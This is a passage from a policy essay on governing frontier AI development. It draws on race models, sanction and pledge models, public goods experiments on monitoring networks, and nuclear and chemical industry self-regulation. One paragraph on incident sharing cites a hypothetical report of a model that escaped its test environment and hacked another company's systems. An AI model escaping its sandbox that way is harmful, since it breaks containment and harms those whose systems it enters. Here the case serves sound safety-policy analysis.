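Suppose instead that one company in five has had an incident and the other four cannot prove they haven't. Admitting an incident costs a company 50 in lost business. If every affected company hides its incident, customers give each silent company a 20% chance of having had one, which costs it an expected 10 (20% of 50). The affected company loses less by hiding its incident than by disclosing it, so it stays silent. The four unaffected companies also lose 10 each, because customers cannot tell them from the affected one.

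The result changes if hidden incidents tend to become public. If customers have a 60% chance of discovering a hidden incident, and the company then loses 100, an affected company that stays silent loses at least 60 on average. It now prefers to admit the incident and lose 50. Customers can then take silence as a sign that nothing happened, and the unaffected companies lose nothing.

A company can also avoid choosing between disclosing and hiding incidents by not looking for them. If it has never searched its test records, it can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents. Punishing companies harshly for what they disclose may therefore discourage them from searching as well as from disclosing. Outsiders can respond by asking whether a company has searched. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements in July 2026 gave outsiders more reason to ask other developers this, and to treat a refusal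 to answer as a bad sign.

### What racing companies know about each other

Information about the capability of a company's systems may have quite different effects from information about their failures. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The model also varies the teams' "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

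For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, a team that knows neither team's capability expects to win half the time, and cutting safety would improve its chances too little to justify the added danger. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes the risk of cutting safety. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the other team is close behind. Ignorance is safest in both rows, but the second row is an exception to the rule that more knowledge means more danger. Enmity is low there and the teams differ little in capability, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge.

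Some experimental evidence supports the idea that weak competitors gamble. In a typical race game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe step is worth 1.0 and an unsafe step 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and a player who takes unsafe steps risks losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used another idealised race and found that players who fell behind were more inclined to take risks. The researchers had not specified this analysis in advance, and unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, so the finding needs confirmation.

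Secrecy about capabilities can make it harder for competing firms to sustain a slower pace. This happens in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. A plausible reason is that a firm will hold back in return for a rival's restraint only if it can see that restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become visible to others only after a delay, so a firm may see its rival's restraint late. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors leaves out this drawback of secrecy because its teams choose only once and cannot respond to one another.

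### Sanctions and pledges in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds sanctions to a race between two companies. In its main example, a company that cuts corners advances 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The first to finish takes a large prize, but a company that cut corners loses everything with probability *r*. Two unsafe companies do better on average than two safe ones when 1.5 × (1 − *r*) is greater than 1, that is, when *r* is below about 33%. Companies that imitate whoever is doing best keep cutting corners until *r* reaches about 78%, because an unsafe company takes the whole prize from a safe one. Between 33% and 78%, they therefore end up cutting corners even though both would be better off safe.

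A safe company can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it, but this also slows the safe company. When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, such sanctions can reduce unsafe behaviour even if they slow the punisher as much as the target. In the public goods game, by contrast, the punisher usually has to lose less than the target for punishment to work. In a race, a sanction delays a prize worth far more than anything the companies earn along the way.

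When the risk is below 33%, effective sanctions that are easy to impose can discourage companies from taking risks that would have benefited both of them, which Han and his co-authors call over-regulation. However, a failed gamble in their model hurts only the company that took it. If it also hurt rivals or the public, cutting corners would be worth the risk in fewer cases.

Companies can also reward safe rivals, for instance by sharing knowledge with them. Rewards avoid over-regulation but usually reduce unsafe behaviour less than sanctions do. They encourage free riding, because a safe company does best by accepting knowledge without sharing any.

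In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), the two companies can pledge to work safely before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a company that breaks it faces sanctions. At low risk, companies that refuse to pledge do best, and they remain free to take worthwhile risks. At intermediate risk, companies that pledge and punish violators do best. In the main version of the model, these companies cut corners when a rival refuses to pledge, so refusing gives the rival no advantage.

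Some companies keep their pledges but leave others to punish those that don't. An outside institution can do the punishing instead, with similar results, although the model leaves out the institution's cost. If sanctions are weak, companies that pledge and then cheat can survive.

Neither model tests sanctions with limited reach, because the companies meet in pairs and a punisher can always see and act on what its rival did in the previous round. A company also cannot hide an incident from its rival.

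### Separating failures from capabilities

If knowledge of capabilities can speed up a race while knowledge of failures prevents accidents, developers might share only information about failures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes something close to this. Developers would tell only governments about their training methods and upcoming models, but would tell other developers and independent experts as well about incidents, near misses and safeguards.

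Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. A report that a model escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems helps rivals secure their own tests, but it also shows them what the model can do. Their list of risks to share with other developers includes evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. If Armstrong and colleagues are right, that evidence could lead a company that is behind to skimp on safety. The reporting company could describe the faulty test set-up and the repair but leave out how skilled the model was, though rivals would then find it harder to judge how urgent the repair is.

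To discourage free riding, Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute some. In the six-company example, a company that could reach three rivals would disclose an incident if access to the others' reports were worth more than 4 to it. But withholding an incident report from a company that contributes nothing leaves the probability of an industry-wide accident one percentage point higher, which raises the expected loss of each of the six companies by 2.

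## Experiments that restrict who can monitor and punish whom

The models above assume how often people punish and how offenders react to a fine. Experimenters can measure both by having volunteers play the public goods game for real money. In an experiment that many others have since extended, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let every member of a group see what each of the others had contributed and then pay to reduce the others' earnings. Contributions rose. *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) reports that the players who changed groups after every round, and so had no lasting relationship to protect, still contributed 58% of their tokens.

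Players who cared only about money would have contributed nothing. These games end after a known number of rounds, so a selfish player gains nothing by punishing in the last one. Without the threat of punishment, selfish players have no reason to contribute in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Real people evidently punish anyway, at least when everyone can monitor and punish everyone else. Later experimenters restricted which players could monitor and punish which others.

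### Everyone sees, but only some can punish

In *Incomplete Punishment Networks in Public Goods Games*, Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015) put 336 volunteers in the United States and Britain into 84 fixed groups of four for twenty rounds. Each player kept the same letter, from A to D, so the others could track that player's behaviour. In each round, players had 10 tokens to keep or contribute, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, as in the five-player example. Players then received six more tokens, some of which they could spend on fines. Each token spent on a fine took three from the target, and a player could spend at most two on any one target.

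All players saw everyone's contributions and fines, and the networks differed only in who could punish whom. In the complete network, everyone could punish everyone. In the pairwise network, A and B could punish only each other, and so could C and D. In the "untouchable" network, A, B and C could punish one another, but D could neither punish nor be punished. Other groups had no punishment.

A player who keeps all 10 tokens gains 6 by doing so. In a complete network the three others can together take up to 18 tokens from that player. In a pair the partner can take only 6, which just cancels the gain. Pairs might therefore do worse because each player has fewer punishers or because the total fine is smaller. To separate these explanations, Leibbrandt and colleagues ran extra groups in which each punisher could spend more on a target, so that everyone within reach again risked losing up to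 18 tokens. These are the averages per round for each type of group:

| Punishment network | Number of groups | Contributions (out of 40) | Tokens spent on punishment | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12.5 | – | 71.5 |
| Complete | 17 | 26.0 | 2.5 | 69.5 |
| Untouchable | 15 | 19.9 | 2.3 | 66.8 |
| Untouchable, larger fines | 11 | 23.7 | 1.7 | 71.3 |
| Pairwise | 14 | 14.9 | 1.2 | 68.4 |
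| Pairwise, larger fines | 12 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 67.3 |

Without punishment, contributions fell from about 20 tokens in the first round to between 5 and 7 in the last. Complete networks kept them at around 25. Pairs with ordinary fines contributed only slightly more than groups without punishment, and the difference could easily be chance. The untouchable networks contributed clearly more than groups without punishment. They contributed 6 tokens less than the complete networks, but this gap could also be chance.

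Punishment did not raise the groups' earnings. Each token contributed raises the group's earnings by 0.6 tokens, while each token spent on punishment lowers them by 4, including the three taken from the target. Punishment therefore raises earnings only if each token spent on it brings in more than about 6.7 extra tokens of contributions. Compared with the groups that had no punishment, each token brought in about 5.3 in the complete networks and 2.1 in the pairs. Punishment might have done better in a longer game, because the groups without it earned more mainly in the first few rounds and the last one.

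Larger fines raised contributions in the pairs only from 14.9 to 16.9 tokens, still 9 below those in the complete networks, although players in both risked losing the same amount. Leibbrandt and colleagues conclude that the structure of the network matters more than the total capacity to punish. The strength of the evidence depends on the test. If structure made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time according to a comparison of group averages, and about 1% according to a regression in the supplement.

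Their finding that larger fines make little difference is less certain. With so few groups, the published averages are compatible with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 6 tokens to a gain of about 10. The experimenters tried the larger fines only in the United States, where pairs with ordinary fines had contributed just 11.8 tokens. Groups with larger fines contributed 5 tokens more than those six American groups, which is about two fifths of the gap between the American pairs and the American complete networks.

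Pairs may also have failed because two players are too few to profit from cooperating on their own. If A and B contribute everything and the other pair contributes nothing, A and B get back 8 tokens each, 2 fewer than if they had kept their tokens. Two players therefore gain by making each other contribute only if the other pair contributes too, which they cannot force. Three players who contribute everything get back 12 tokens each, so A, B and C in the untouchable network can gain even if D never contributes. If this explains the failure, pairs should do better when each player gets back more than 0.5 tokens for every token in the pot, instead of the 0.4 used in the experiment.

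The players' behaviour fits this explanation. Players in pairs adjusted their contributions to the other pair's behaviour about as strongly as to their own partner's. Players who had given more than the others tended to give less in the next round, even when they could not punish the low contributors.

In the untouchable networks, D contributed 3.9 tokens on average, while each of the others contributed 5.9. D also earned more, 20.8 tokens a round compared with 16.0 for the others. The computer had assigned the letters at random, so selfish people seeking out protected positions cannot explain the difference. D's immunity had little visible effect on the others' cooperation, since players in complete networks contributed 6.5 tokens each, not significantly more than A, B and C.

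Fines also had unwelcome effects. Players who had contributed less than average received the heaviest fines, but some above-average contributors were fined too. Leibbrandt and colleagues trace much of this to revenge, because players tended to fine whoever had fined them in the previous round. In pairs with ordinary fines, players contributed less after being fined, whereas in pairs with larger fines they contributed more. In several treatments, punishment rose sharply in or near the last round, when it could no longer do much to improve anyone's behaviour. Some players evidently punish out of anger, which helps to explain why second-order free riding is less common in experiments than it would be if players were purely selfish.

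### When players can also see only some of the others

Carpenter and colleagues restricted what players could see as well as whom they could punish. They recruited 264 students in New York and Berkeley to play in groups of four for fifteen rounds. The computer reshuffled the groups after every round, but each player kept the same position in the network. Players received 25 tokens a round, and each token put in the pot again returned 0.4 tokens to every group member. Players paid half a token for each token they took from someone else. They learned the group's total contribution, but saw individual contributions only for the players they could punish.

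The experimenters compared eight networks. A one-way link means that one player can watch and punish another who cannot watch or punish back.

| Network | Players | Share of tokens contributed | Chance of a fine for contributing nothing | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 16 | 56% | 48% | 31.6 |
| One-way circle: each watches the next player | 16 | 60% | 69% | 30.0 |
| Two-way circle: each watches both neighbours | 20 | 55% | 42% | 28.6 |
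| Star: one player in the centre, linked both ways to the other three | 36 | 51% | 47% | 30.7 |
| Guard: one player watches three, nobody watches the guard | 68 | 33% | 37% | 28.3 |
| Line: the first watches the second, the second the third, the third the fourth | 64 | 25% | 25% | 27.6 |
| One-way circle of three, with a fourth player isolated | 16 | 38% | 51% | 28.1 |
| Two-way circle of three, with a fourth player isolated | 28 | 45% | 18% | 30.4 |

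The upper four networks are "connected", meaning that a chain of links leads from every player to every other. Contributions were about 5 tokens out of 25 higher in these networks, after Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the networks' other features. The complete network did no better than the sparser connected ones. Caisl (2013) also varied both information and punishment in *Fragmented Networks and Sustainable Cooperation in Public Good Experiments* and likewise identifies fragmentation as an essential network property.

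Connection may not be the real cause, because someone watches every player in all four connected networks, while at least one player is unwatched in each of the other four. The experiment therefore can't show whether groups need a connected network or only need someone watching every player. Leibbrandt and colleagues studied pairs in which each player had a punisher, but no links joined the two pairs. The pairs' low contributions suggest that a punisher for everyone is not enough, at least when the groups that discipline themselves are too small to profit from it.

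Groups in the complete network earned the most because their members fined one another less heavily. A player who contributed nothing was about as likely to be fined there as in the two-way circle or the star, but each fine was smaller. Carpenter and colleagues suggest a coordination problem, in which three people who can all punish the same offender must each guess how much the other two will punish. In the star, only the central player can punish the three at the edge, and central players spent more on punishment than members of the complete network did.

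Players punished more over one-way links than over two-way links. Carpenter and colleagues explain this by saying that players with two-way links feared starting feuds. That explanation fits their design rather badly, because the groups changed every round and a player who was fined could not expect to identify the punisher later. Players may instead have felt more responsible when they were the only ones watching somebody.

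People also responded to parts of the network beyond their own neighbours. Players with one watcher and one target contributed 60% of their tokens in the one-way circle of four but only 27% in the middle of the line. Their immediate situation was the same in both networks, but everyone in the line could see that nobody could punish the first player. First players contributed 20%, less than players in any other position.

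Some of these comparisons involve very few people. Carpenter and colleagues ran 14 sessions and used one network in each, so at least two of the eight networks had only one session. People in the same session are repeatedly regrouped and influence one another's choices, so the 240 decisions made by 16 people in the one-way circle are far from independent. After allowing for differences between individuals, only the guard and the line fall clearly below the complete network. The isolated players contributed about as much as their groupmates, unlike D in the experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues, but there were only 11 of them.

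Carpenter and colleagues also estimate how many links a group of four should have. They report that extra links raise earnings up to about four links, lower them between roughly five and eight, and raise them again from nine to the maximum of twelve. Their networks had 3, 4, 6, 8 or 12 links, so the evidence for the rise after eight comes only from the complete network, which has twelve. The estimate is too fragile to guide the design of a real network, and it treats all networks with the same number of links alike. The star and the two-way circle of three both have six links, but only the star connects all four players.

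The guard network may have done badly because the same player could never be punished. Carpenter and colleagues mention an experiment by O'Gorman and co-authors in which a randomly chosen player became the sole punisher each round. In that experiment, the complete network was less efficient than the rotating punisher. A single punisher avoids duplicate fines, and rotation means that nobody is permanently immune, although differences in design between the two experiments could also explain the contrast.

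Less extreme differences in protection from punishment have a similar effect. *Asymmetric network monitoring and punishment in public goods experiments* (Boosey and Isaac, 2016) compared a network in which some players had more potential punishers than others with a complete network and a circle. Average contributions were significantly lower in the uneven network, and the entire shortfall came from the player who faced only one potential punisher.

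*Network Monitoring and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Boosey and Isaac, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players with few watchers retaliated more often than others against earlier punishment, which may have discouraged others from punishing them. Such players have less to lose from a quarrel because fewer people can join in. Having few watchers can therefore protect an offender by reducing the number of possible fines and by making the remaining punishers more reluctant to act.

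In *Monitoring and punishment* (2018), Shreedhar and co-authors tested such restrictions in a game about a common resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, where a free rider takes too much instead of giving too little. They compared a complete network with a two-way circle and a one-way circle. The game was played only once, which rules out revenge and reputation, so any effect of the network on how much people take must come from what they expect the others to do.

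The two circles differ in the number of their links as well as the direction. In a group of four, the two-way circle has eight links and the one-way circle has four. A difference in behavior between them could therefore come from the loss of mutual punishment or from the smaller number of punishers. To separate these causes, an experiment would need two networks with the same number of links for each player, where some links are mutual in one network and all are one-way in the other.

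### Why the results seem to disagree

Leibbrandt and colleagues found that cooperation suffered badly in one of their incomplete networks, while Carpenter and colleagues found that a complete network was no better than some sparse ones. Differences between the networks explain most of this disagreement. Leibbrandt and colleagues split the group in half or cut off one member, but did not test a circle or a star, which have few punishment links but still connect everyone. Carpenter and colleagues tested both and found little loss, though contributions fell in their experiment too when the network left somebody out. The experiments suggest that removing links does less harm when the remaining links still connect everyone.

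What players know might still matter. A player in one of the pairs could see exactly who in the other pair was free riding but could not punish them, and often responded by contributing less. Players in the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues had less information, but they could infer something from the group's total. Suppose a player in the one-way circle contributes 20 tokens, sees that their target also contributed 20, and learns that the group's total is 60. The other two must have contributed 20 between them. The player knows that at least one of them gave less than the full 20, but can't tell, for example, whether one gave 20 and the other nothing or both gave 10.

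Such partial knowledge may protect cooperation, because a player who cannot identify a free rider has less reason to feel cheated by anyone in particular. Or it may damage cooperation by making people suspect everyone. Comparing the two experiments can't show which is true, because they also differ in the price of a fine and in whether the groups stayed together. Players in fixed groups can both earn a reputation and take revenge.

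A cleaner test of the effect of monitoring would keep the punishment links fixed and compare groups that see every contribution with groups that see only their neighbours' contributions. Leibbrandt and colleagues instead kept every contribution visible and removed punishment links, so their design measures only the effect of restricting who can punish whom.

### Whether large groups must fail

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) ran public goods experiments without punishment in groups of between 4 and 100 people. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* reports that, with the return from the pot held at 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 provided the public good more efficiently than smaller groups. These results don't support David Hume's eighteenth-century claim that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they shared but a thousand people could not, because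 each would try to leave the work to the others.

However, holding the return constant favours large groups. At 0.3 per member, a contributed token is worth 1.2 tokens to a group of four and 30 to a group of 100, so the larger group has far more to gain from cooperating at the same cost to the contributor. The comparison is fair for a pure public good, but not for a benefit that members have to divide.

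In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) varied group size and whether each player could monitor and punish all of the others in the group, half of them, one of them or none. He assigned 735 students to groups of five or ten, which the computer reshuffled after each of ten rounds. Players received 20 tokens a round, and the pot returned either 0.375 or 0.75 for each token contributed. Each punishment point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, but ten points for the same target cost 30.

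The groups of ten contributed at least as much as the groups of five, and significantly more in the pooled data. When players could punish all or half of the others, contributions rose to nearly 100% by the end in the groups of ten but stayed near their starting level in the groups of five.

Carpenter chose the two returns so that one comparison would not favour large groups. A contributed token is worth 3.75 in total to a group of five with a return of 0.75, and the same to a group of ten with a return of 0.375. His separate estimates point to higher contributions in the groups of ten under every monitoring condition, even though contributing cost each of their members more. He doesn't report a direct test of this comparison, so it supports the main result but isn't conclusive.

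Restricting monitoring reduced contributions far more than enlarging the group did. Players who could watch half of the others contributed almost as much as those who could watch everyone. When each player could watch only one other, contributions were no higher than without punishment. Carpenter had predicted this pattern from computer simulations with five fixed types of player, including free riders, unconditional contributors and two kinds of punisher.

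Carpenter's experiment does not show that members must be able to watch at least half of the group, because it does not distinguish between a sufficient share of the group and a sufficient number of punishers. In a group of five, half of the others is two people. In a group of ten, it is four or five, and Carpenter tested nothing between that and a single watcher. If two punishers are enough in a group of any size, each member of a large group would need to watch only a small part of it. The deterrence condition allows for this, but the experiment does not test it.

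Even the evidence that two watchers are enough is mixed. In groups of five with the higher return, contributions were clearly higher with two watchers than without punishment. With the lower return, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, although the gap between two watchers and one had widened by the final rounds.

Players in the groups of ten did leave some of the punishing to others, which is second-order free riding. Carpenter estimates that, for the same amount of observed free riding, they spent about 2.5 tokens less on punishment than players in the groups of five, a large difference given the average of 2.8. He compares this with the bystander effect, in which people help a stranger less readily when others could help too. He argues that the greater number of punishers in the larger groups more than made up for each player's lower spending.

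Offenders' reactions also seem to have mattered. When everyone could watch everyone, below-average contributors raised their next contribution by about 0.3 tokens for each punishment point they received. They raised it by about 0.6 tokens when half of the group was watching, but by only about 0.1 with a single watcher. A single watcher's fine therefore had less effect than a fine of the same size from several people. Carpenter speculates that people give way to a shared norm but resent criticism from one individual.

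Players who had contributed more than average usually reduced their next contribution after a fine. Punishing the wrong person therefore wastes the punisher's money and can also pull the best contributors down towards the average. Groups whose members see only part of what happened may make this mistake more often.

Carpenter's result for single watchers conflicts with the one-way circle of four, where each player also had just one watcher and contributions reached 60%. His result deserves more weight because single watching failed to help in all four combinations of group size and return, and his sixteen conditions averaged about 46 people each, while the one-way circle had 16. However, one watcher may matter more in a group of four, where that watcher is a third of a player's groupmates, than in a group of ten, where the watcher is a ninth.

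### Small groups inside a larger one

When people can punish only those near them, they may use punishment to serve the interests of their own group. *Cooperation, punishment, and group change in multilevel public goods experiments* studies this problem with two local groups nested in a larger one. Most earlier experiments on punishment had one group and one public good, so players could help either the group or themselves.

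An example with invented numbers shows what a second level changes. Six players are split into two local groups of three, and each player can punish only the other two in its own group. A token in the local pot pays 0.5 to each of the three local members, a total of 1.5. A token in the global pot pays 0.3 to each of the six players, a total of 1.8. The six players therefore earn the most in total if everyone contributes to the global pot. But when a player moves a token from the local pot to the global one, the other two members of its group each lose 0.2. The three players in the other group each gain 0.3, but they cannot reward the player who moved the token or punish the other two members of that player's group.

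Members of a local group might fine a player for contributing to the global pot. More punishment within local groups could then raise contributions while sending less of the money where it does the most good. Whom members punish depends on which kind of contribution they regard as the norm, and people who identify with the larger group might instead punish those who contribute only locally.

The pairs in the experiment by Leibbrandt and colleagues did not face this conflict, because there was only one pot and a token in it was worth as much to a player's partner as to the other pair. Cooperation still broke down, so local punishment can fail even when neighbours want the same thing as everybody else. It can also fail because players have to choose between local and global benefits.

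## Evidence from nuclear power, chemicals, aviation and cybersecurity

Real safety schemes are harder to evaluate than experiments in which a computer assigns who can punish whom, because companies choose whether to join. They often join after a serious accident, while the government is also tightening its rules. If safety then improves, the cause may be the scheme, the accident, the new rules or the kind of company that joined. Four American cases are still worth studying because the companies in them had far more at stake than volunteers playing for a few dollars.

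### Nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, US nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates their plants and gives them the findings privately. In *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over a hundred interviews, Rees describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation and a powerful force behind the change in the industry's safety practices.

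INPO works mainly through chief executives. Its plant evaluations are widely known within the industry, and its usual sanction is embarrassment. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), top executives from every US nuclear station take part. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting where the plant evaluations are discussed, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to face colleagues who know about it. Michael Morris, the chairman of a company that ran both nuclear and coal-fired plants, said he always knew what was happening at his nuclear plant but was less sure about two of the coal-fired units.

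Claims Journal attributes INPO's success to this private criticism and not to federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. Events at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by the Philadelphia Electric Company, suggest that private criticism sometimes must be backed by all three.

In December 1985 an INPO study concluded that the company's performance was still declining, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The following month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low". The campaign group's *Peach Bottom Chronology* adds that INPO had counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. In June 1986 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fined the company $200,000 for errors by licensed operators and wrote to the chairman about the operators' complacency.

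Neither letter solved the problem. In March 1987 the NRC received information that operators had slept in the control room and had sometimes left it unattended. The NRC checked the information and ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down the reactors on 31 March (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). One reason for the order was that plant and corporate managers had failed to identify and correct the problem (NRC, 1988, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*). But the company's chairman had received two written warnings about his staff's conduct, so lack of information was probably not the main obstacle.

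The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, mostly for plant changes and replacement electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That is about 1,250 times the 1986 fine. The NRC later imposed a further fine of $1.25 million, the largest in its history, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

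INPO's criticism seems to have had more effect once the reactors were shut down. On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote another letter about what he called serious performance problems at the plant. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, commenting in his covering letter that Pate's letter raised no new substantive issues (Austin, 1988). He resigned five days later, after the publication of an INPO report that called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). By then the company needed the NRC's permission to restart, so a bad opinion from INPO could prolong an expensive shutdown.

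INPO can also take its evaluations to the regulator. King and Lenox write in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it did so twice and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They presumably mean Peach Bottom, which Three Mile Island Alert describes as the only plant the NRC had ever ordered to shut. But Stello attributes that order to the information about sleeping operators, so it is unclear how much INPO's evaluation contributed.

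Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", meaning that it could punish companies that ignored INPO and check INPO's work from outside. The watchdog group POGO didn't see the NRC as much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, its 1996 report, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. But a regulator that seldom acts can still deter companies if its penalties are large enough. For example, a 1% chance of a $250 million shutdown has the same expected cost as a certain fine of $2.5 million.

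Insurers might provide a second backstop, though no insurer took any of the actions at Peach Bottom described here. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered proposing a body like INPO for offshore drilling. That body's evaluations might have gone to insurers as well as regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). An insurer could then raise a careless company's premiums without waiting for an accident. The commission's co-chairman wanted any new body to supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reports.

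It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the industry, because it covers every US nuclear plant and there are no non-members to compare. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly all companies adopt a programme at the same time. Interviews can show that executives felt pressure from their peers, but not what they would have done after Three Mile Island with only the regulator watching them.

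### Chemicals

Many chemical companies stayed out of their industry's programme, so members can be compared with non-members. The industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between individual companies, so one company's carelessness also hurt careful companies.

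In October 1989 the chemical industry's main US trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it. The programme set out more than 100 management practices, but companies chose their own targets. For example, a company had to work continually at reducing waste but could decide by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox studied the programme. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The approach was partly due to competition law, which limits joint action by rivals.

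Members could still put pressure on one another informally. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where leading companies could identify laggards and negotiate with them. The association considered reputation and shaming its most effective tools. But *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had identified collective-action problems in the programme, and King and Lenox set out to test whether informal pressure was enough.

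King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were participating in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit. If the normal amount falls from 100 units to 95 in a year while a factory's emissions fall from 120 to 110, the factory has cut its emissions by 10 units but improved by only 5 relative to similar factories. This measure stops a company from looking good merely because the whole industry is getting cleaner.

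The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members. They also polluted more than expected for their size and business. From 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly than non-members on the relative measure, but the gap was small: 0.045 points a year, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left, the difference could easily have been chance, though this test was weak because few companies changed their status. The study therefore gives no sign that the program sped up improvement, and only limited evidence that it slowed it.

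The pattern was similar for absolute emissions. After 1990, the yearly rate of emissions cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members most, by drawing public attention to them. It may also have given members a "smoke screen", because outsiders could no longer easily tell a careful company from a careless one. A more innocent explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more accurately at the start, or may already have made the cheapest improvements.

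The larger difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure might force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme would then take less extra work, and the company's plant in Louisiana would become a member too. The pressure in New Jersey gives the company no direct reason to pollute less in Louisiana, so a change there can be attributed to the programme.

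The final estimate covers 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part in the programme released 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not. That is a large difference for an industry whose pollution fell by about 4% a year. The estimate could still be misleading if a company under pressure in New Jersey moved its dirtiest production to Louisiana, because the method would attribute the effect of the move to the programme.

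The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They estimate that participation prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is quite uncertain, but both estimates suggest that participation reduced accidents at a time when the association was expelling nobody.

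One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its own workers, while much of the damage from pollution falls on other people. A company that learns at a meeting how to prevent explosions has good reason to use the advice even without the threat of sanctions. Sanctions would then matter more for getting companies to do things that mainly benefit others, such as publishing accounts of their own failures.

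Responsible Care later became stricter. One of the programme's defenders told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the association had added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, members had to obtain third-party certification. King and Lenox had hoped that outside verification would let the programme fulfil its promise by exposing poor performers and making sanctions possible.

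Two studies found no such improvement. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change at members' facilities with the change elsewhere. Certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) reports the same for emissions at 821 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so the first study might have missed a modest benefit. Another possible explanation is that the deterrence condition was not met. Certification raises the chance of detecting a careless company, but if detection has few consequences, the expected penalty stays close to zero. Certification nevertheless continues. The association, now the American Chemistry Council, reported nearly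 1,200 facilities with third-party audits in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025).

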